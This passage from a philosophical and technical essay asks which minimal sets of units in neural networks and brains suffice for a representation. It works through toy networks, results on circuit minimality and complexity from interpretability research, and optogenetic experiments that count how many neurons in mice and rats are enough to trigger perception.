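| same | same | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| same | different | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | no |
| different | same | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | no |
| different | different | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | yes |

Suppose the system's state has to reveal whether the faces match. Unit w is sufficient by itself, and so are p, q and r together, though no two of them are. The layer therefore contains two minimal sufficient systems for the same content, and the network uses both.

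If the state has to reveal the correct answer instead, the minimal sufficient systems are {p, q} and {r, w}. If an experimenter must be able to make the network treat matching faces as different, and different faces as matching, in all four cases, the system must contain p, q and w. Changing w alone has the right effect only when the shapes differ and the faces match.

Geiger and colleagues add that content depends on how the network behaves with new inputs. A child who has learned the task with shapes and faces should manage it with shapes and arrows, provided the child can tell up from down. If the child fails, B₂ represented at best sameness within some limited domain. Errors raise a further difficulty. Suppose a network follows the circuit except that it treats one mismatched pair as matching. A more complicated circuit that includes this exception would describe the network exactly,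 and under that description there is no error. We can say the network misrepresents the pair only if we have a reason to prefer the simpler, less accurate description, such as that it predicts new cases better or that the larger system corrects the answer.

### Regions, operations and history

So far the vehicles have been units or sets of units. Shea (2007), in *Content and its vehicles in connectionist systems*, urges researchers to be explicit about what type of thing carries content in a neural network. As Geiger and colleagues describe his proposal, vehicles could be something like sets of points in the space of a group's activations. In the first hidden layer of the hand-built network, the vehicle of "the faces are the same" would then be the point where u and v are both 0, and the vehicle of "the faces are different" would be the region containing (1, 0) and (0, 1). Feraz Azhar (2016)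 made a related proposal in which the vehicles are polytopes, regions with flat sides. Williams and colleagues mention both philosophers as forerunners of current debates about whether networks represent contents as directions.

Regions do not provide minimality either. Adding an idle unit to the group adds an axis to the space, and the old region extends along it and remains sufficient. If the group contains two copies, a single region can cover the points at which both indicate the same content. This gives the content a single location but does not show which units the network could lose. A theory needs more than geometry to exclude unread copies. Shea holds that we are justified in attributing representations to a network only if they play a pivotal role in how it generalises to new cases.

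Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit in which even regions are not enough. One element, D₁, registers whether the shapes match. Another, D₂, calculates the final answer directly from all four inputs, and the output copies D₂. D₁ is therefore an unread copy, and changing it does not affect the answer. Yet the circuit is mathematically equivalent to the two-step one, since B₂ is 1 exactly when D₁ and D₂ are equal. Geiger and colleagues suggest that the vehicle of "the shapes are the same" is an operation on the circuit that holds D₁ at 1 and makes D₂ compare only the faces. The circuit then answers as though the shapes match, which changes nothing if they do.

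It is hard to say what a minimal vehicle of this kind would be, because an operation does not have parts in the way a group of cells does. A smaller operation that changes only D₂ would have the same effect on the answer, so requiring minimality would exclude D₁, the one element that registers whether the shapes match. Geiger and colleagues accept that many people will deny that such a circuit really works in two steps, and they attribute this to a sense of what makes a good explanation. If researchers allow operations and translations of any complexity, nearly any network can count as carrying out nearly any algorithm, so the account needs some restriction.

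In later work, Shea ties content to task functions, which are robust behaviours that natural selection or learning has stabilised. A component represents a property if the information it carries about that property helps explain how the system performs such a function. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, discuss what this implies for Swampman, an imaginary duplicate of a human being created by chance when lightning strikes a swamp. Shea accepts that Swampman's states would have no settled content until it had begun to interact with its surroundings and learn. If so, the present state of a set of parts is never sufficient for content on its own. We can still ask which parts of a trained network are sufficient, but we then have to treat its training, like the rest of the network, as a background condition.

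### Features and propositions

Chalmers argues that interpretability researchers should look for propositions, and for a system's attitudes to them, as well as concepts or features. The concepts "kill" and "humans" could be active in a system that represents "kill humans" and in one that represents "don't kill humans". A system might also represent an earthquake either as something that has happened or as something to bring about.

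Suppose a model reads "Greg lives in Italy and Anna lives in France" and then the same sentence with the countries exchanged. Parts that indicate only which people and countries the text mentions will be in the same state both times, so they are not sufficient for "Greg lives in Italy". A sufficient system must also include whatever connects each person with a country. Chalmers describes work in which Jiahai Feng and colleagues used one probe for names, another for countries and a third for the connections between them, and combined the results into propositions. Feng and colleagues had found that the model connects two items by giving them matching values in a special subspace of its activations.

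Other propositions may not be in the activations at all. Chalmers distinguishes occurrent judgements, which are active at a particular time, from dispositional beliefs, which people keep while asleep. The belief that Paris is the capital of France is dispositional in this sense. In a neural network, he says, activations would encode the judgement and weights the belief. A search for the minimal system sufficient for "the capital is Paris" could therefore turn up either a few activations in one run of the model or a set of weights that is the same in every run.

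### Uncertain content and uncertain vehicle

We can know which state matters without knowing what it represents. Baker and colleagues give the example of the frog's optic tectum, a midbrain region that responds to small dark moving spots and helps produce the frog's strike at prey. Its causal role has been clear for decades, but researchers still disagree about the content and format of its representations. Landau and Keren describe a general version of this difficulty, which the philosopher Jerry Fodor called the disjunction problem. If a state usually occurs when a dog is in view but sometimes when a horse is in view in poor light, correlation alone does not show whether it represents dogs and is sometimes wrong, or represents "a dog, or a horse in poor light" and is always right.

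Harding's requirement that an ablation leave other properties alone is meant to reduce this uncertainty. One vector may encode both a sentence's grammatical structure and whether each noun in it is singular or plural. If an intervention on number accidentally scrambles the structure too, the verb may change, and the experimenter may wrongly conclude that the model was using number. Inputs in which the two properties vary separately can help distinguish them. If no intervention can change one without the other, Harding allows that there may be no fact about which one the vector represents.

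The vehicle can be uncertain even when the content is clear. Someone may be sure that a model distinguishes singular from plural subjects without knowing which heads carry the distinction. Redundancy causes this kind of uncertainty, and better measurement does not always resolve it. In the hand-built network, we know every weight and what w indicates, but the second hidden layer still contains two minimal sufficient systems.

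The two questions also affect each other. Unit u alone is sufficient for "only the first face is smiling" but not for "the faces are the same". If an experimenter never showed the network a pair in which only the second face was smiling, u would also seem sufficient for sameness. A mistake about the content, or too narrow a range of cases, can therefore make part of the vehicle look like the whole.

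### Deflationary and pluralist views

Some philosophers doubt that we need to settle what representation is before we can explain how brains or networks work. Richmond, in *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?*, argues that talk of representation helps scientists apply the structure of one domain to another. An engineer who thinks of circuits as representing logical functions can use the structure of logic to arrange the wires. Similarly, researchers study the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek device for calculating astronomical relationships, by describing one of its parts, a pin that moves in a slot, in terms of the Moon's uneven motion. This description helps them model the device whether or not the pin and slot meet a philosopher's definition of a representation.

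On this view, there doesn't have to be a further fact about whether w or the group of p, q and r is the real representation of the faces. Either description may help someone follow the calculation. This makes the problem of redundancy somewhat less pressing, but a researcher who wants to control the network's answer still has to change p, q and w, whichever description they use.

Pluralists keep the notion of representation but expect more than one answer. Shea (2013), in *Naturalising Representational Content*, argues for pluralism about what determines content. Mallory, in *Formats of representation in large language models*, argues that a neural network may contain several vehicles and several formats of representation, so we should not look for a single one of either. Williams and colleagues similarly question the assumption that every network has one true decomposition into parts, and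 recommend judging decompositions by how well they support understanding, prediction and intervention.

A pluralist need not worry if a network has several minimal sufficient systems, or if dividing it up differently would produce different ones. But once a researcher has decided which parts to consider, which cases to include and what the system has to be sufficient for, the network's weights determine which sets of parts are sufficient and which of those are minimal.

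## When a minimal sufficient set exists and when it is unique

Whether a network has one minimal sufficient set or many can depend on its weights, as an example with six units shows. Suppose a network's input is one bit, 0 or 1. Units 1 to 5 each copy the bit, and the output is their majority value. Unit Z also copies the bit, but no later unit takes input from it. This is a simplified version of the case that caused difficulties for Chalmers's union clause, which had five groups of cells and an unused sixth.

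### Three ways of counting

In normal runs, all six units are 0 or all six are 1, so the state of any one unit is enough to tell what the bit is. The empty set is not enough, so each unit alone is a minimal sufficient set. The network therefore has six such sets, one of which is Z alone.

Take a single run in which the bit is 1. An experimenter holds some of the units at 1 and may set the others to anything. Holding any three of units 1 to 5 at 1 guarantees that the output stays 1. Holding only two is not enough, because the other three could all be 0. There are ten ways to choose three units from five, so there are ten minimal sufficient sets, and Z is in none of them.

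This count depends on the run. If units 4 and 5 are already 0 because of an earlier intervention, the output is still 1, but units 1, 2 and 3 form the only minimal sufficient set. If only unit 5 is 0, any three of the other four units form a minimal sufficient set, so there are four such sets.

Under a stricter test, a set is sufficient if its state determines the output in all 2⁶ = 64 possible settings of the six units. As with the five groups of cells, no four of units 1 to 5 are enough, because they may split evenly, and Z never affects the output. Units 1 to 5 are therefore the only minimal sufficient set.

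The stricter test also allows a set to be sufficient for the output but not for the input bit. In normal runs the two are always equal, so a set that determines one determines the other. When experimenters can overwrite the units, the two can differ. Units 1 to 5 still determine the output, but even all six units do not determine the input bit, since their values may come from the experimenter.

### Finite networks have at least one

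Chalmers's argument that at least one minimal sufficient system must exist applies to any finite network whose units are together sufficient, but it can fail in an infinite one. For example, an endless row of units could all copy the bit, with an output that is 1 exactly when infinitely many of them are 1. In a run where the bit is 1, holding any infinite group of units at 1 guarantees an output of 1. Removing one unit from an infinite group leaves a group that is still infinite, so no sufficient set is minimal. The same could happen in theory if someone divided brain tissue into regions with no lower limit on their size.

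The cases also have to include some in which the content is absent. If a researcher studies "the capital is Paris" using only prompts about France, the content is present every time, so the empty set is sufficient for it and is the only minimal sufficient set.

### Why counting every combination gives a single set

The uniqueness of the five-unit set is not specific to this network. *Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) gives a short proof that there is only one minimal set whenever all combinations of values are considered. The proof is about the inputs of a fixed decision system, but it works equally well for internal units.

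Suppose two sets of units, S and T, each determine the output over all settings. Let p and q be any two settings that agree on the units S and T share. Let r be the setting that gives the units in S their values from p and all other units their values from q.

1. r agrees with p on all of S, so r and p have the same output.
2. r agrees with q on all of T. Units of T outside S have their values from q, and units in both sets have the same value in p and q. So r and q have the same output.
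3. Therefore p and q have the same output.

Any two settings that agree on the shared units therefore produce the same output, so the shared units are sufficient by themselves. If a network had two different minimal sufficient sets, their overlap would be a sufficient proper subset of at least one of them, but a minimal set has no sufficient proper subset.

The proof fails at the construction of r when we consider only normal runs. Let S be unit 1 and T be Z. They share no units, so any two settings agree on the overlap. If p has every unit at 0 and q has every unit at 1, then r has unit 1 at 0 and every other unit at 1. This setting never occurs in a normal run, so the sufficiency of S and T over normal runs implies nothing about it.

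For a test on a single run, such as the one that gave ten sets of three, step 2 fails instead. Every setting is allowed, but the test covers only settings in which the units in T have their values from that run, and in r they have their values from q.

Chalmers's conditions C, which allow limited stimulation, lie somewhere between normal runs and all settings. We can see what happens there by counting how many of the six units electrodes may change at once:

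| Units changed at once | Possible settings | Minimal sufficient sets for the output |
|---|---|---|
| none | 2 | six sets of one |
| at most one | 14 | twenty sets of three |
| at most two | 44 | six sets of five |
| three or more | 64 | one set of five |

The second row matches the case of the five groups of cells, where any three were enough and Z could be one of them. If electrodes can change up to two units, at least three of any five still have the correct value. If they can change up to three, all 64 settings of the six bits are possible, because in any setting one of the two values appears at most three times.

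Stronger stimulation therefore doesn't steadily reduce the number of candidates or gradually push out the unread copy. Z belongs to one of the six sets in the first row, half of those in the second, five of the six in the third, and none after that.

When every setting counts, we can find the minimal set by examining the units one at a time. Simas shows that it contains exactly those units that can change the output in at least one setting while all the others stay the same. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) had proved similar results for input features in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*. They call a feature necessary for an input if changing it alone can change the prediction, and the only minimal set consists of the features necessary for at least one input. In our network, no unit is necessary in a normal run, but each of units 1 to 5 is necessary in some setting where the five split three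 against two.

Bassan and colleagues also show that there can be a very large number of minimal sets when the test covers only one input. For a function much like the majority, the number grows roughly as 2ⁿ/√n, where n is the number of features. With 21 copies instead of five, our single-run test would give 352,716 minimal sets of eleven copies each.

### The same classifier with eleven blocks or fifteen

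Simas measured the effect of the range of cases on a classifier for handwritten digits. The classifier was a decision tree, which applies a series of tests to an image to classify it. Each image consisted of sixteen blocks, each with four possible values. Simas asked which blocks were enough to recover all of the tree's predictions, including the wrong ones.

On 510 distinct images that the tree had not seen in training, a search through all 65,536 sets of blocks found nine minimal sufficient sets, the smallest five of which had eleven blocks each. Over all 4¹⁶ (about 4.3 billion) combinations of block values, the only minimal sufficient set had fifteen blocks, leaving out block 13. The analysis also found pairs of images on which an eleven-block set failed. In one pair, the images differed only in the top-left block, which that set omitted, and the tree classified them differently.

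Many of the 4.3 billion combinations look nothing like handwriting. Including them gives a single minimal set, which is larger partly because of these unrealistic images, but excluding them may leave several minimal sets to choose from. Simas recommends that researchers who want to restrict the cases to plausible images justify the restriction independently and then rerun the analysis.

### Four notions of minimality

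Interpretability researchers call a set of a network's parts a circuit if they propose that it produces some behaviour. They usually test the set by ablating everything else, and call it faithful if it still reproduces the whole network's output. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) distinguishes four senses in which a faithful circuit can be minimal.

Their example is a network with two input bits, x₁ and x₂. It combines six units by exclusive or (XOR, written ⊕), which gives 1 if an odd number of them are 1 and 0 otherwise:

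- v₁ = x₂
- v₂ = v₃ = x₁
- v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂
- v₆ = x₂ ⊕ x₂, which is always 0

v₂ and v₃ cancel, as do v₄ and v₅, so the output is always x₂. Ablating a unit sets it to 0, which has the same effect in an XOR as leaving it out. A circuit is faithful if its output is x₂ for all four inputs.

There are two ways to build a faithful circuit. One is to include v₁ and then take both or neither of v₂ and v₃, and both or neither of v₄ and v₅. The other is to leave out v₁ and take exactly one unit from each pair. Each recipe gives four circuits, and adding v₆ to any of them makes no difference, so 16 of the 64 possible sets are faithful. We can then count how many satisfy each notion:

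| Notion | Requirement for a faithful circuit | Example | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | removing some single unit breaks it | all six units | 16 |
| Locally minimal | removing any single unit breaks it | {v₁, v₂, v₃} | 8 |
| Subset-minimal | removing any non-empty group of units breaks it | {v₂, v₄} | 5 |
| Cardinally minimal | no faithful circuit has fewer units | {v₁} | 1 |

Local minimality is a weak requirement. The circuit {v₁, v₂, v₃} meets it because removing any one unit changes the output, even though removing v₂ and v₃ together does not. Quasi-minimality is weaker still, since a quasi-minimal circuit may contain any number of units that have no effect on the output. Hadad and colleagues illustrate quasi-minimality with the set from v₁ to v₅, but that set is also locally minimal, because removing any one of its units changes the output.

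Chalmers's definition corresponds to subset-minimality. By that standard, this network has five minimal circuits, namely v₁ alone and the four that contain one unit from each pair.

When there are several minimal sufficient sets, the smallest cannot stand in for the rest. *Minimal Witness Reinforcement Learning* (Tsui, Ye and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a server that goes down if its power supply fails, if both of its mirrored disks fail, or if one disk and the processor fail. The smallest sufficient cause is the power supply failure, but a technician who knew only about that cause would not protect the server against the others. The causes that matter are all the minimal ones, and none of them contains another.

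### Adding units can break a circuit

A test of sufficiency is monotonic if every set that contains a passing set also passes. All the tests on the majority network are monotonic, because knowing or fixing the states of more units can't make the output less determined. The ablation test on the XOR network is not monotonic, because the circuit {v₁} passes and {v₁, v₂} fails. The larger circuit fails because v₂ contributes x₁ and v₃ is not there to cancel it. Adding v₃ makes the circuit faithful again.

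If a test is monotonic, every locally minimal circuit is also subset-minimal. Suppose removing a group of units from a locally minimal circuit left a faithful circuit. Because the test is monotonic, putting back all but one of those units would also give a faithful circuit. That one unit could then be removed on its own without breaking the original circuit, which contradicts local minimality. Researchers who know their test is monotonic therefore need to check only single removals.

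Hadad and colleagues prove that a test is monotonic if the experimenter gives the units outside the circuit activations from other runs, rather than setting them to 0, and the circuit has to pass for every choice of those runs. The available runs must also cover at least the inputs on which the experimenter tests the circuit. A unit added to the circuit takes its value for the current input, which is one of the values it could already have had outside the circuit. The smaller circuit has therefore already passed with every combination of activations that can occur in the test of the larger one.

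This reasoning works only if activations from different runs can be mixed freely and still count as possible. The XOR network shows why. If all the outside units take their values from one other run, v₂ and v₃ still agree, as do v₄ and v₅, so {v₁} passes. But {v₁, v₂} fails whenever x₁ differs between the two runs, because v₂ has the current value and v₃ has the other one. If the experimenter may also take v₂ from one run and v₃ from another, {v₁} no longer passes. A circuit must then contain all of v₁ to v₅, so the only minimal circuit has five units instead of one. Free mixing plays the same role as setting r in the uniqueness proof, since both require combinations that the network never produces by itself.

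Tsui and colleagues describe how to make any test monotonic by counting a set as sufficient if any part of it passes the original test. In the XOR network, {v₁, v₂} then counts as sufficient because {v₁} does. This does not change which sets are minimal, but applying it directly would require searching the subsets of every candidate. In their experiments on circuits in a language model, they use the original test and accept locally minimal circuits.

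### Removing one unit at a time

The most common way to look for a small circuit is a greedy search. It starts with the whole network, goes through the units in some order, and discards each one if the remaining units still pass the test without it.

In the single-run test on the majority network, a search in the order Z, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 discards Z, 1 and 2 and keeps 3, 4 and 5. The reverse order keeps 1, 2 and 3. The search keeps whichever three read units come last, so it can return any of the ten minimal sets. A researcher who runs one search and reports "the circuit" is therefore reporting one of ten equally good answers. If the set has to settle the output in all 64 settings, the order makes no difference because there is only one minimal set. Bassan and colleagues prove that, for input features, the minimal set under this requirement is unique in general.

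Greedy search on the XOR network, with ablation to 0, has the opposite problem. Every order gives the same set, v₁ to v₅, because v₆ is the only unit that can be removed by itself. The search misses that v₂ and v₃ could be removed together, and that v₁ alone would be enough. Agreement between searches in different orders is therefore no evidence that the set is small.

Hadad and colleagues show that when the test is monotonic, a single pass always ends with a subset-minimal circuit. The search keeps a unit only if removing it would break the circuit at that point. Later steps only remove more units, so removing that unit from the final circuit would break it too. Without monotonicity, a search has to repeat passes until it can remove nothing more, and even then it guarantees only a locally minimal circuit.

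Removals that are safe only in combination also matter in simulations of real nervous systems. In *ApproxBrain*, Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues (2026) describe a search that can remove several neurons at once or put one back while removing another. They applied it to a model of a fruit fly's walking circuit that other researchers had reduced to 148 neurons. The search had to keep all the input and motor neurons, and removing any of the three interneurons between them destroyed the walking rhythm.

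Whether this circuit is unique depends on how much loss the test permits. Without interneuron 1167, the circuit's average loss on the walking score was 0.912, but with neuron 86 in its place, the loss was only 0.078. At a permitted loss of 0.05, the substitute fails, and the 148-neuron circuit is the only one of its size that Mahdavi and colleagues found. At 0.10, alternatives with 148 or 149 neurons also pass. These results come from a simulation, not living flies, but they show that two parts can be such close copies that the threshold determines whether they count as alternatives.

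### Blocking sets

Instead of asking which units are enough, we can ask which disturbances are enough to break the behaviour. A blocking set is a set of units whose disturbance breaks it whatever else the experimenter keeps. If the test is monotonic, these are exactly the sets that break the whole network when they alone are removed. For the majority network, the counts are as follows:

| Cases considered | Minimal sufficient sets | Minimal blocking sets |
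|---|---|---|
| normal runs | six sets of one | one set of six |
| one run, other units free | ten sets of three | ten sets of three |
| all 64 settings | one set of five | five sets of one |

In normal runs, the information about the bit is lost only if all six units are lost. If the set must determine the output in all settings, losing any one of units 1 to 5 makes it insufficient. Extra copies therefore make sufficient sets smaller and blocking sets larger.

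Sufficient sets and blocking sets determine each other. A sufficient set must overlap every blocking set, because otherwise it would remain intact when the blocking set was removed. Conversely, if a set is not sufficient, the units outside it form a blocking set that it does not overlap. The minimal sufficient sets are therefore the sets that overlap every blocking set and have no proper subset that does. Likewise, the minimal blocking sets are the minimal sets that overlap every sufficient set. Mathematicians call a set that overlaps every member of a collection a hitting set.

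Hadad and colleagues use this duality to look for the smallest circuits. They search for blocking sets of one unit, then of two, and so on, and compute the smallest set that shares a unit with every blocking set found so far. No faithful circuit can be smaller than this set, and if the set is faithful, it is a smallest circuit. In the single-run test on the majority network, the search finds no blocking sets of one or two units and ten of three. Any two read units miss the blocking set formed by the other three, so no sufficient set has fewer than three units.

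Hadad and colleagues applied the method to a digit classifier with 31 units, using blocking sets of up to three units. Some circuits found by the greedy search were as small as the lower bound, which proves that no smaller circuits existed. They also measured how well circuits hold up when the inputs and the activations outside the circuit vary.

The duality depends on monotonicity. In the XOR network with ablation, removing any one of v₁ to v₅ from the full network breaks its output. A set that overlaps every such removal must therefore contain all five units, even though v₁ alone is faithful.

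### How hard it is to find or count the sets

A classifier with 31 units has about two billion subsets of units, and checking them all already takes a lot of computation. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025), Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham ask whether any general method can avoid such a search for multilayer perceptrons, which are networks of ordinary units arranged in layers. Their results concern the worst case, with units ablated by setting them to 0.

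Adolfi and colleagues prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether a network has a circuit of at most u neurons that gives the right output for one input. A proposed circuit can be checked by running it once, but an algorithm that always found one in time polynomial in the network's size would also solve thousands of other problems for which no such algorithm is known. If the circuit has to work for all inputs, even checking a proposal means ruling out every possible counterexample, and the problem belongs to a class that is probably harder still. The problem remains hard for shallow networks, and also when a circuit that is only nearly the smallest is acceptable.

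Counting sufficient circuits, the problem that matters most for redundancy, is also intractable in general. Adolfi and colleagues prove this for a single input and for all inputs, whether or not the circuits must be minimal.

Quasi-minimal circuits for one input are easy to find. Suppose we list the neurons in any order and ablate a longer and longer stretch from the start of the list. The output is right with nothing ablated, and we assume it is wrong with everything ablated, so at some point ablating one more neuron must turn it from right to wrong. Binary search finds such a neuron in about 20 tests for a million neurons, whereas a greedy pass would need a million tests. The circuit left just before that neuron is ablated needs it, but may contain many others that do nothing.

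Adolfi and colleagues think this explains some of the mixed results of automated circuit discovery. A well-known method that Arthur Conmy and colleagues published in 2023 tries removing components one at a time and leaves out those with little effect on the output. Since it runs in polynomial time, it is unlikely to solve the hard problems, but it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits. These work on the tested inputs but may fail on others, and they can be much larger than necessary. Adolfi and colleagues leave open how hard it is to find a subset-minimal circuit of any size. One greedy pass would find one if the test for sufficiency were monotonic, but it is not when components are ablated to 0.

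Whether a minimal set is unique also affects how hard it is to find. For the input features of a neural network, Bassan and colleagues find that the smallest sufficient set is easier to identify when it must be sufficient for all inputs than when it must be sufficient for only one. For one input, there may be exponentially many candidates, and each needs its own check. For all inputs, there is only one minimal set, so a verification program can check separately whether each feature ever matters. Simas similarly finds that excluding some combinations of values allows a choice between minimal sets again and makes the problem harder.

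Particular networks can be much easier to analyze than the worst case. The digit classifier that Simas studied had 121 leaves, the endpoints of its branches, and comparing pairs of leaves with different predictions was enough to cover all 4.3 billion inputs. Adolfi and colleagues consider checking whether a network's output stays the same no matter which k neurons are removed from a chosen group, such as a set of suspected copies. This is hard in general but feasible when the group is small. A group of 20 neurons has about a million subsets, so an experimenter could test them all for a given input, but a group of 100 has about 10³⁰.

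## How few neurons are enough in a brain

A researcher can find the minimal sufficient sets of a six-unit network by trying every combination of values. Nobody can try every combination in a living brain, but experimenters can make a few chosen neurons fire and watch whether the animal behaves as if it had perceived something. Estimates from such experiments in rats and mice range from one neuron to about forty, depending on the task, which cells the experimenters choose, and how reliably the animal has to respond before the cells count as enough.

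### One neuron in a rat

In 2008, researchers reported that making a single neuron fire in a rat's barrel cortex, the part of the brain that processes touch from the whiskers, could change the rat's behaviour. *What a single neuron contributes to perception and behaviour* describes how such experiments work. The animals first learn to lick when they notice weak electrical pulses to the cortex, which excite an unknown number of cells. Once the animals can report small currents, the researchers mix in trials in which they make only one cell fire, using an electrode placed beside it. They also include catch trials, with no stimulation, as a control.

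The rats responded significantly more often when a single neuron fired than in catch trials, but the neuron produced a response in only about 5 percent of trials on average. Probable inhibitory cells, which make other neurons less likely to fire, had stronger and more variable effects than probable excitatory cells. Borst and Houweling (2018), in *Single-cell stimulation in barrel cortex influences psychophysical detection performance*, conclude that the brain gives disproportionate weight to inhibitory cells and to deep cells that respond strongly to touch, so neurons in this area are not interchangeable.

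A neuron with this effect can make the difference in whether the rat reacts, as one more vote can tip a close election. But it is not sufficient in Chalmers's sense, because in most trials it fired and the rat did not react.

### Fourteen neurons or thirty-seven

Dalgleish, Russell and colleagues (2020), in *How many neurons are sufficient for perception of cortical activity?*, counted cells more precisely. They added two proteins to neurons in the upper layers of the mouse barrel cortex, one that makes a cell fire under light and one that glows when the cell is active. A laser split into many spots could activate chosen cells while a microscope showed which cells responded. The number that responded was slightly under half the number targeted, and the researchers counted only the cells that responded.

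The mice learned to lick for sugar water when diffuse light activated the whole area, and later when the laser targeted 200 chosen neurons. By the end of training they licked in 88 percent of the 200-neuron trials and in 11 percent of catch trials. Dalgleish and colleagues then tested six mice with groups of 5 to 200 targeted neurons. The probability of a lick followed an S-shaped curve, rising a tenth of the way to its maximum at about 14 activated neurons, half of the way at 22, and nine tenths at 37.

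Dalgleish and colleagues put the threshold of perception at 14 neurons, but the mice still missed most stimulations of that size. If "sufficient" means that the response nearly always follows, 37 neurons is the better figure. Both are tiny fractions of the roughly 400,000 neurons in the barrel cortex. An earlier experiment with diffuse light put the threshold at about 60 neurons, although the researchers had to estimate the number of active cells afterwards from brain tissue.

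The researchers chose these neurons because they responded to laser light, regardless of which stimuli normally excite them. With practice, the mice improved about as much when the researchers stimulated different neurons in each session as when they stimulated the same ones. The mice had evidently learned to detect extra activity in that part of the cortex, whichever cells produced it. A lick in this task shows that the mouse noticed something, but not whether it felt a touch on a whisker or something it had never felt before.

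### Groups of neurons with a known content

To learn anything about what neurons represent, experimenters have to stimulate neurons whose normal stimulus they know and compare the animal's response with its response to that stimulus. Marshel, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Cortical layer–specific critical dynamics triggering perception*, did this in the primary visual cortex (V1) of mice. Seven mice learned to lick when they saw vertical stripes and to hold back when they saw horizontal ones. For each orientation, the researchers identified about 40 neurons that responded mainly to it. They also randomly chose control groups of the same size from the surrounding cells.

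One mouse told the two orientation-selective groups apart in the first session with light instead of stripes. The other six did so with light alone after several sessions in which the researchers paired stimulation with very faint stripes. Over the following weeks, five mice chose correctly in 89 percent of trials with light alone and 91 percent of trials with clearly visible stripes. Three of the seven mice eventually learned to tell the random groups apart.

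Good performance alone is weak evidence of what the stimulated cells represent, because some mice also learned to lick when one random group fired and not when another did. Stronger evidence comes from groups that Marshel and colleagues had never stimulated before. Four mice immediately discriminated new groups of vertical-preferring and horizontal-preferring cells, but mice could not do this with new random groups. Since the mice had not learned any response to the new vertical- and horizontal-preferring groups, the most likely explanation is that activating them had an effect similar to seeing the stripes.

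Even so, the mice only had to choose between two alternatives. Marshel and colleagues conclude that each group of neurons produced a percept closer to its own visual stimulus than to the other one, and the task can't show more than that. A mouse might have seen stripes, or something vague that looked slightly more like vertical stripes than horizontal ones.

Experiments in monkeys have provided richer evidence about content, but they activated many more cells. *Perceptography unveils the causal contribution of inferior temporal cortex to visual perception* (2024) uses machine learning and the monkeys' behaviour to produce pictures of what they perceive when light activates about one cubic millimetre of the inferior temporal cortex. Nobody has obtained such a picture for a group of twenty cells.

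Marshel and colleagues also varied how many neurons they stimulated. Performance levelled off at about 20, and cells in layer 5, a deep layer that sends signals out of the cortex, were more effective than the same number in layers 2 and 3. The two most sensitive mice could discriminate the orientations with only two layer-5 neurons stimulated per orientation, though this result rests on 24 trials in one mouse and 23 in the other. Stimulating a single neuron was not enough for any mouse.

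### What a few cells set off

When two neurons are enough, they may be activating many others. Carrillo-Reid, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Controlling Visually Guided Behavior by Holographic Recalling of Cortical Ensembles*, studied this in mice that had learned a similar task with striped patterns. In V1 they found a group of about 14 neurons, the "Go ensemble", that regularly fired together when the mouse saw the pattern that signaled it to lick. Some of these neurons could activate the rest, a property known as pattern completion.

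Carrillo-Reid and colleagues scored each mouse by the percentage of Go patterns it licked to, minus the percentage of other patterns it licked to. With faint patterns, six mice scored 58 on average. The average rose to 83 when the researchers also stimulated at least two pattern-completion neurons. As a control, they stimulated other members of the same ensemble, which did not recruit additional cells.

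They then stimulated two pattern-completion neurons while the mouse looked at a grey screen. The whole ensemble fired in only about 5 percent of these trials. The performance score was 71 in those trials and 18 when only part of the ensemble fired. Stimulating one neuron never recalled the ensemble.

Two neurons could therefore trigger the behaviour, but their state was not sufficient for it, because in about 95 percent of trials they fired without the ensemble. The ensemble is a better candidate for the vehicle. However, the researchers sorted trials into full and partial recall after seeing what the cells did, which weakens the comparison, because a more alert mouse might both complete the pattern more easily and lick more readily. *The influence of cortical activity on perception depends on behavioral state* (2024) supports this worry, reporting that the effect of cortical activity on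 perception varies with the animal's state and with what it is sensing.

Marshel and colleagues found recruitment on a larger scale. They trained a classifier to tell vertical from horizontal stripes using only the activity of neurons that they had never stimulated and that were far from the stimulated ones. When they activated the vertical-preferring group without showing any stripes, the classifier usually labeled the activity of these other neurons "vertical". This happened even in mice that had never learned the task. Trained mice performed better in the conditions where the classifier performed better.

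Later experiments have found the same kind of spread. In *Probing inter-areal computations with a two-photon holographic mesoscope* (2026), researchers activated V1 cells that prefer the same orientation without showing an image, and a decoder trained only on responses to images could classify the resulting activity. *Recurrent pattern completion drives the neocortical representation of sensory inference* (2025) concerns illusory contours, the edges people see between separate shapes where no line exists. In four mice, stimulating the V1 neurons that respond to such contours caused pattern completion within V1. Neither result shows how many cells an animal needs to report something.

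Stimulating a group of neurons does not always recruit others. In the barrel cortex, Dalgleish and colleagues found that activating more target neurons suppressed more of their neighbours, and that the number of active targets predicted licking while activity in the neighbours did not. They suggest that cells with the same preferred stimulus tend to excite one another, whereas an arbitrary group mainly triggers general inhibition. According to *Feature-specific inhibitory connectivity augments the accuracy of cortical representations* (2025), stimulating V1 cells with a shared preference can also have opposite effects on the rest of V1, depending on how many cells are stimulated.

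### The intact brain

All these results depend on a brain that is otherwise working normally. The stimulated cells need neighbours to recruit, later areas that respond to them, and muscles that move the tongue. In Chalmers's terms, the stimulated cells are at most part of a core correlate.

A small group of neurons also needs its neighbours not to interfere. Carrillo-Reid and colleagues stimulated 6 to 13 randomly chosen neurons outside the Go ensemble while the Go pattern was on the screen. The number of responding Go neurons fell from about 6 to about 1, and the mice's score fell from 82 to 67. Activating a few cells while the others stay at their usual level of activity is therefore a much easier test than the single-run test on the majority network, in which the other units could take any value.

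Carrillo-Reid and colleagues conclude from the same experiment that activity in ensembles can be necessary and sufficient for the behaviour. Yet during the disruption the Go ensemble appeared in only about 4 percent of Go trials, and the mice still scored 67, where 0 would mean licking equally often to both patterns. The ensemble improved performance, but the mice must usually have relied on other neurons, probably ones outside the small patch that the researchers were recording.

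Training is also part of the background. Dalgleish and colleagues note that untrained animals cannot detect the activation of single neurons, and that animals usually need practice with stronger stimulation before they respond to the activation of small groups. They think this learning probably happens in areas that receive signals from the barrel cortex. If so, the same 37 neurons could be in the same state before and after training, but the mouse would report the stimulation only after training.

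### Why many small groups can each be enough

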